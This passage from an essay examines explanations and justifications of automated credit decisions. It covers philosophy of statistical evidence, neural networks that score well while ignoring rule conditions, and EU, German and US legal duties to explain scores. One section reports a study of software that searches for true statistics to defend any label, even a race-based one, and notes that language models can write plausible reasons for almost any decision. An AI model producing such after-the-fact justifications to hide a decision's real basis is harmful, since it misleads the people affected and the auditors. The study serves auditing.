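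Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, writing at about the same time, focused on the applicant's side. They describe an explanation as an account of the system itself, while a justification refers to a standard outside the system, such as a law, a policy or an agreed objective. Under their definitions, an applicant contests a decision by arguing that it fails the standard, and the organisation has to justify the decision by arguing that it meets the standard. The woman could contest the bank's decision using its stated aim and the 10% figure, but only if the bank disclosed both.

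People often call all of this "explanation". *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), includes explanations of the data behind a decision, the steps taken to make it fair, the system's performance, and its impact on people. Several of these belong in a justification, and no attribution method produces them.

### Judging people by statistics

Even if the default rate for people like her were 50%, the woman might object that the bank should judge her and not people like her. Participants in the experiments by Binns and colleagues made this objection, and philosophers of law have long discussed a similar one. In a common version of an example that Charles Nesson introduced in 1979, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one did not take part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet convicting him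 on that basis seems wrong. Convicting him on a good eyewitness's testimony seems acceptable, although eyewitnesses may be wrong more than 1% of the time.

Philosophers have explained the difference in several ways. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence about an individual has to be causally connected to what he did. The eyewitness reports the attack because she saw him take part, whereas the 99% figure has no such connection to him. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher emphasise *sensitivity*: if he had stayed out of the attack, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the statistic would still have counted against him. Martin Smith focuses on whether an error would need explaining. If the witness is wrong, there must be some reason, such as bad light or a lie, but if the prisoner happens to be the innocent one, no explanation is needed, because one of the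 prisoners had to be innocent.

These accounts don't transfer directly to loans. A default lies in the future, so it can't have caused anything in the applicant's file. A refusal also doesn't blame or punish the applicant, so the bank may need less proof than a court. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) remark in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* that statistical explanations suit law less well because law focuses on specific circumstances, but a lender has to predict whether an applicant will repay.

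Sensitivity still helps to distinguish better grounds from worse ones. If the applicant were a careful borrower, her record of payments would probably look different, but her postcode might not. Enoch and colleagues connect sensitivity with incentives. If the court will convict every prisoner in the yard whatever he does, the threat of punishment gives them no reason to stay out of the attack. Similarly, if a bank refuses everyone from a postcode, paying bills on time won't help the people who live there get a loan.

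The strongest reply is Frederick Schauer's argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgement relies on generalisations. A jury believes an eyewitness because people with a clear view usually recognise a face. A loan officer who meets an applicant and finds her honest relies on a generalisation about how honest people behave, which is probably less accurate than the bank's statistics. This argument defeats the demand that a bank use no statistics, but people can still object to particular ones.

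Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has suggested that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. By this standard, the bank fails to treat the woman with the high income as an individual, because it has her income on file and ignores it. Ben Eidelson adds that a decision-maker should give weight to how a person has used her own freedom to choose, and not treat her future choices as already settled. On that view, her own payments count for more than her neighbours' defaults, even if both predict equally well. A bank could object that it loses the same amount whichever input failed to predict the loss. Whether it should give up some accuracy to treat people this way is a moral question that it can't settle with its data.

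### Right answers for wrong reasons

A bank may justify a decision with a good rule while its model follows a different rule that usually gives the same answers. Steging and colleagues tested how reliably a model's accuracy indicates that it has learned the right rule. They repeated Trevor Bench-Capon's 1993 experiment, which used an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Claimants had to meet six conditions, including an age requirement that differed for men and women and a requirement on distance to the hospital that depended on whether the spouse was an in-patient.

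The researchers generated cases from the rule and trained small neural networks on 2,400 of them. The networks were right about 99% of the time on new cases of the same kind. The researchers then tested the networks on claimants who met every condition except possibly one. The networks did about as well as random guessing: they were right 50% to 53% of the time when only age and sex decided the case, and 50% of the time when only the distance and type of patient decided it.

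The networks could score so highly because most ineligible claimants failed several conditions at once, about four on average. In the original experiment, checking only four of the six conditions classified 98.95% of cases correctly. Training on 50,000 cases raised accuracy to 99.8% on ordinary cases, but only to between 60% and 67% on the two special tests. Training on ineligible claimants who each failed exactly one condition worked much better. With 50,000 such cases, a network with one hidden layer was right about 98.5% of the time on age and 97% on distance.

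The researchers found a similar problem with Dutch law on compensation for harm. Networks trained on 500 cases decided roughly 97% of all possible cases correctly, but often predicted a duty to pay when the harm could not be attributed to the person's fault or responsibility. An official who justified one of those decisions by citing the legal rule would be citing a condition that had little effect on the network's output.

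These tests need no attribution and no access to the inside of the model. A bank could create files that differ only in the condition at issue to check whether its model applies the rule it gives to customers. Steging and colleagues knew the correct answer to every case because they had written the rule themselves, but nobody has a complete rule for who will repay a loan. The bank can still test the parts it is sure of, for example that a change of surname should not change the result. Similarly, Babic and colleagues point out that law schools might agree that only grades and test scores should count and still need a model to decide how much weight to give each.

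### Justifications that hide discrimination

A dishonest organisation could look for a respectable reason only after its model has made a decision. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how often this would work. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida and tested several systems that labelled each person as a high or low risk of reoffending. One copied the COMPAS labels, one ranked people by race, one correctly predicted who would reoffend, and one assigned labels at random.

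They then wrote software to justify whatever label a system had given a defendant. It searched for a true statement that people who shared up to three of the defendant's characteristics had reoffended significantly more, or less, often than arrested people in general. The software could use criminal history and the current charge, but not race, sex or age. The defendant could check the statement against public records, but he could not see that the software had tried a huge number of combinations and picked one that supported the label. With so many combinations, some of the patterns would have been due to chance.

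Many people have some characteristics that suggest high risk and others that suggest low risk. Suppose a man faces a serious charge but has no earlier convictions. The software can give the charge as the reason if the system labels him high risk, or his clean record if it labels him low risk. For 850 of the 1,235 people in the test (69%), the software had a usable statement for either label.

| System | Labels the software could defend | Agreement without race | Agreement with race allowed |
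|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS labels | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| Ranking by race | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| Perfect foresight | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| Random labels | 83% | 50% | 50% |

The first column shows that a system that sorted people by race could have given nearly nine in ten of them a defence they could check. The second measures how often the people to whom a statement applies received the label it was supposed to defend, which they could find out by pooling their cases. The racist system scores 62%, but an honest simplification of the COMPAS labels scores only slightly higher, so Zhou and Joachims found no threshold that would expose the racist system.

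The results in the last column suggest that it is better for auditors to construct their own statements and allow these to mention race. Agreement then rises to 92% for the racist system and hardly changes for the others. The auditors need a large set of decisions and the characteristics of the people concerned, but no explanation from the organisation.

The statements in this study would not be justifications in the fuller sense, because the organisation never committed to a rule or showed that it applied one consistently. But someone who receives a single statement can't easily tell whether it meets that standard, especially since a language model can now write fluent reasons for almost any decision. Babic and colleagues accept that organisations can invent justifications, and that some may use them merely to placate people. They still see value in making an organisation say something that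 others can challenge. To challenge it effectively, people need to see more than one case. An applicant who is told that people with two missed payments often default can check whether this is true, but needs other applicants' files to find out whether the bank lends to people who have missed two payments and live in a different part of town.

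## What the law requires a person to be told

A bank that refuses a loan applicant may have a legal duty to explain the refusal. A law could require it to tell her the cause of the refusal, something she could change to get a different result, or a justification. The main rules in the European Union and the United States require causes. A bank can comply with them without convincing her that its lending rule is sensible, but a list of SHAP scores is usually not enough.

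### Who can ask for an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

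These rules are hard to apply to consumer credit because a credit bureau often calculates the score while a bank decides whether to lend. The bureau can say that it made no decision, and the bank can say that it doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with data on about 68 million people, argued that it made no decision in a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Nobody disputed that the scores were automatic or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit (Verfassungsblog, 2023), but it was less clear that a score was a decision.

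In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score (as quoted in National Law Review) when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The duty to explain then falls on the credit bureau, which knows how it calculated the score.

### The procedure actually applied

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR grants a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and about what the explanation must contain. The regulation mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, which is part of its non-binding introduction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled whether the right exists by holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation".

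In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet, which found she was not creditworthy. The bureau told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the bureau had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the bureau would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

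The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. She had to be able to understand which of her data the bureau had used. The CJEU added that, for a credit score, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

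The CJEU reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision unless they understand what led to it. The factors that led to a decision are closer to motivating reasons than to normative ones. The judgment also cites official guidelines under which organisations should describe either the rationale behind a decision or the criteria they relied on, so a bureau can apparently list its criteria without defending them.

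If a bureau believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the bureau's interests against those of the person seeking the explanation. The CJEU held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

SHAP scores would only partly meet this standard. The words "actually applied" rule out an account of a different model, such as a surrogate that misdescribes the case in question. They also count against observational Shapley values, which can assign importance to data that the model never used.

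SHAP scores also don't show how different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual does, but a single one may be an incomplete explanation. If the bureau tells an applicant only that an income of €30,000 would have been enough, she doesn't learn which of her other data it used.

The change also doesn't have to be one she can make. The judgment refers to a variation in the data, so a statement that she would have passed if she were ten years older might qualify. The organisation must therefore give a cause, which it may express as a counterfactual, but it doesn't have to give advice. Bordt and colleagues object more generally that post-hoc methods leave the provider too much choice to serve such laws, and their objection also applies to counterfactuals.

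The judgment requires that people be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The CJEU's press release about it, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". A bare list of inputs might satisfy the judgment's wording but not the press release's. The press release isn't binding, but its wording fits better with the requirement to explain a procedure.

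A German regional court went further two months later. According to the editors' summary of LG Bayreuth (2025), a credit bureau must explain which inputs affect a score, how they affect it and how much weight each has. This comes close to requiring a feature attribution. But this was a lower court, and Germany's highest civil court has since ruled on who can claim such an explanation.

### Proving that the score mattered

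On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) ruled in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). Four people had asked in 2023 how SCHUFA calculated their scores. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, SCHUFA sent them tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of repayment, and referred them to the internet for more information. In 2025 a higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including how it weighted the most important criteria.

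The BGH overturned those orders and sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not established whether a company had relied heavily on any of the scores in a decision about the person concerned. The special right in Article 15(1)(h) applies only if a company did so and the decision significantly affected the person.

A rejected applicant can rarely prove what happened inside a bank, so the BGH made the proof easier. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the applicant only has to show that SCHUFA sent their score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. Some other German courts had required more proof. SCHUFA can still rebut the presumption, as *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, an article on a German advice site, notes.

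The presumption concerns how her score affected the bank's decision, a step that attributions leave out. SHAP values could show how a missed payment affected the score. But if the bank refused her because she had not sent proof of her income, even a perfect account of the score would not explain the refusal. The presumption would then be wrong, but SCHUFA and the bank are much better placed than she is to show that.

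The right still covers only people who have suffered an actual disadvantage. Someone who is about to apply for a mortgage can't use it to find out how SCHUFA calculated her score, even though finding a mistake would help her most at this point. She can still ask for the data SCHUFA holds about her, because the general right of access doesn't depend on a refusal.

The BGH also considered SCHUFA's 2023 answers inadequate. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the answers did not make clear how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. A table that converts a score into a rating and a probability mostly restates the score in other units.

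### Germany's new rule on scoring

German law has required more since 20 November 2026, when section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect. Its wording appears in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the parliamentary committee report that recommended it. Anyone who calculates scores of this kind must, on request, tell the person in clear and simple language:

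- which of her personal data and which criteria went into the score;
- the relative weights of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria, that influence it most;
- how informative her particular score is;
- which scores the company has calculated and who received them.

She doesn't have to show that anyone refused her. She can also contest a decision based on the score, state her own view and have a person decide.

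SHAP values could help only with the second item, and there the word "weight" is ambiguous. It could mean a criterion's importance for people in general or its importance for this person's score. The two can differ greatly, as they did for the high-income woman whom the first bank refused because of her bankruptcy.

The third item goes beyond causes. A person who knows how reliable her score is can judge whether a lender should rely heavily on it, which is one part of a justification. No attribution method tells her how reliable the score is.

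Section 37a also restricts the model. A company may not use age, sex, name, address data, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or specially protected data such as health records. The company must also be able to show, by a recognised statistical method, that every input is relevant to the probability it calculates. This evidence would help justify the score, but it isn't on the list of things the company must tell the applicant.

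The relevance test also requires only an association, so an input such as the number of letters from a debt collector could pass it without causing default.

Banning the use of a protected characteristic can protect an applicant more than an explanation would. If a company isn't allowed to use her address, she doesn't have to find out whether it counted against her, although other inputs may still act as proxies. The ban's limits are uncertain, however. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* points out that the law doesn't expressly say whether "address data" includes how long someone has lived at an address.

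### Replacing the model

SCHUFA also introduced a new score on 17 March 2026, which uses 12 criteria and runs from 100 to 999 points. The earlier score used about 250 criteria, and SCHUFA kept the calculation secret. *Neuer Schufa-Score*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, lists past payment problems and the age of a person's oldest credit card among the new criteria.

This is close to what Rudin recommends, because it replaces an opaque model instead of adding an explanation to it. People who can see their points for each criterion can check the entries against their own records and work out how many points a different entry would have given them. Such a score could meet the CJEU's standard more easily than a post-hoc account of 250 criteria.

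UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules*, relaying a report in Der Spiegel, says that SCHUFA still uses separate old scores for particular industries and clients and will abolish them by the end of 2028. Until then, an applicant may look up her new score and find nothing wrong with it, while the company that refused her relied on an old one. SCHUFA is adding the most heavily weighted criteria and a measure of forecast quality to the information it gives about the old scores.

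Simpler criteria don't remove every complaint either. Between March and May 2026, Germany's federation of consumer organisations collected cases in which people said that their scores had fallen although their finances hadn't changed, or that SCHUFA had answered their questions without giving specific reasons. The federation's report can't show how common such cases are. Someone who knows that a new credit card lowered her score may still reasonably ask why it makes her a worse risk, which the list of criteria doesn't explain.

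### Decisions that a person makes with AI

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessments of creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision". The article applies only where no other EU law gives her this right.

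Suppose a loan officer sees a 12% risk of default and refuses the applicant. To explain the system's role, the bank would have to tell her whether the officer could have departed from the score, how often officers do so, or at least what part the score played in this case. SHAP values don't include any of this. They could help to identify the main elements of the decision if the score determined it, but not if the officer had reasons of his own. Article 86 requires the bank to explain what caused the decision, but doesn't expressly require it to tell her what she could change or to justify its rule.

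The right's start date is unclear. The Act originally applied Article 86 from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and accounts conflict on whether they also postponed Article 86. The article is outside the chapter containing those duties, which suggests that it kept its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are inside that chapter. A bank could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until the classification rules apply.

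### Principal reasons in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. Telling the applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

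Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually scored, and it must disclose a principal factor even if the applicant can't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her, justify using it, or give her advice. It may write "length of residence", for example, without saying that she has lived at her address for too short a time.

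Long before SHAP existed, the commentary described two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a points-based scorecard. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors on which she falls furthest short are the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 75 and she scores 60:

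| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Payment record | 30 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 85 | 25 | 77 | 17 |

Her main reason is income by the first method and her payment record by the second. Because this scorecard only adds up points, the shortfalls equal her interventional Shapley values for the two reference populations, with the signs reversed. The commentary accepts both methods, so two lenders with identical scorecards could lawfully give her different main reasons.

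A lender with a more complex model can calculate SHAP values, rank the inputs that raised the applicant's estimated risk, and translate the top few into short phrases for the notice. The lender has further choices to make, such as whether to combine related inputs. Suppose her income added 3 points to her estimated risk, and four separate inputs about late payments added 2 points each. Income comes first if the lender ranks every input separately, but late payments come first, with 8 points, if it combines the four.

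SHAP values are better suited to American credit notices than to European explanations, because the lender only has to name a few factors, though they must be the right ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use a complex model if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau added that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation.

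In a second circular, in 2023, the regulator warned lenders not to pick the nearest phrase on its sample form if that phrase doesn't reflect the real reason. For instance, if an applicant's profession counted against her in the model, a notice that cited "insufficient income" would probably be unlawful.

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so these circulars may no longer represent its position. The duty to give specific reasons applies either way, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

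An accurate notice can leave a poor decision in place. If an American bank refused the woman with the high income because of her past bankruptcy, it could meet the notice requirement by giving "bankruptcy" as the reason. It would not have to tell her that lending to people like her had been profitable.
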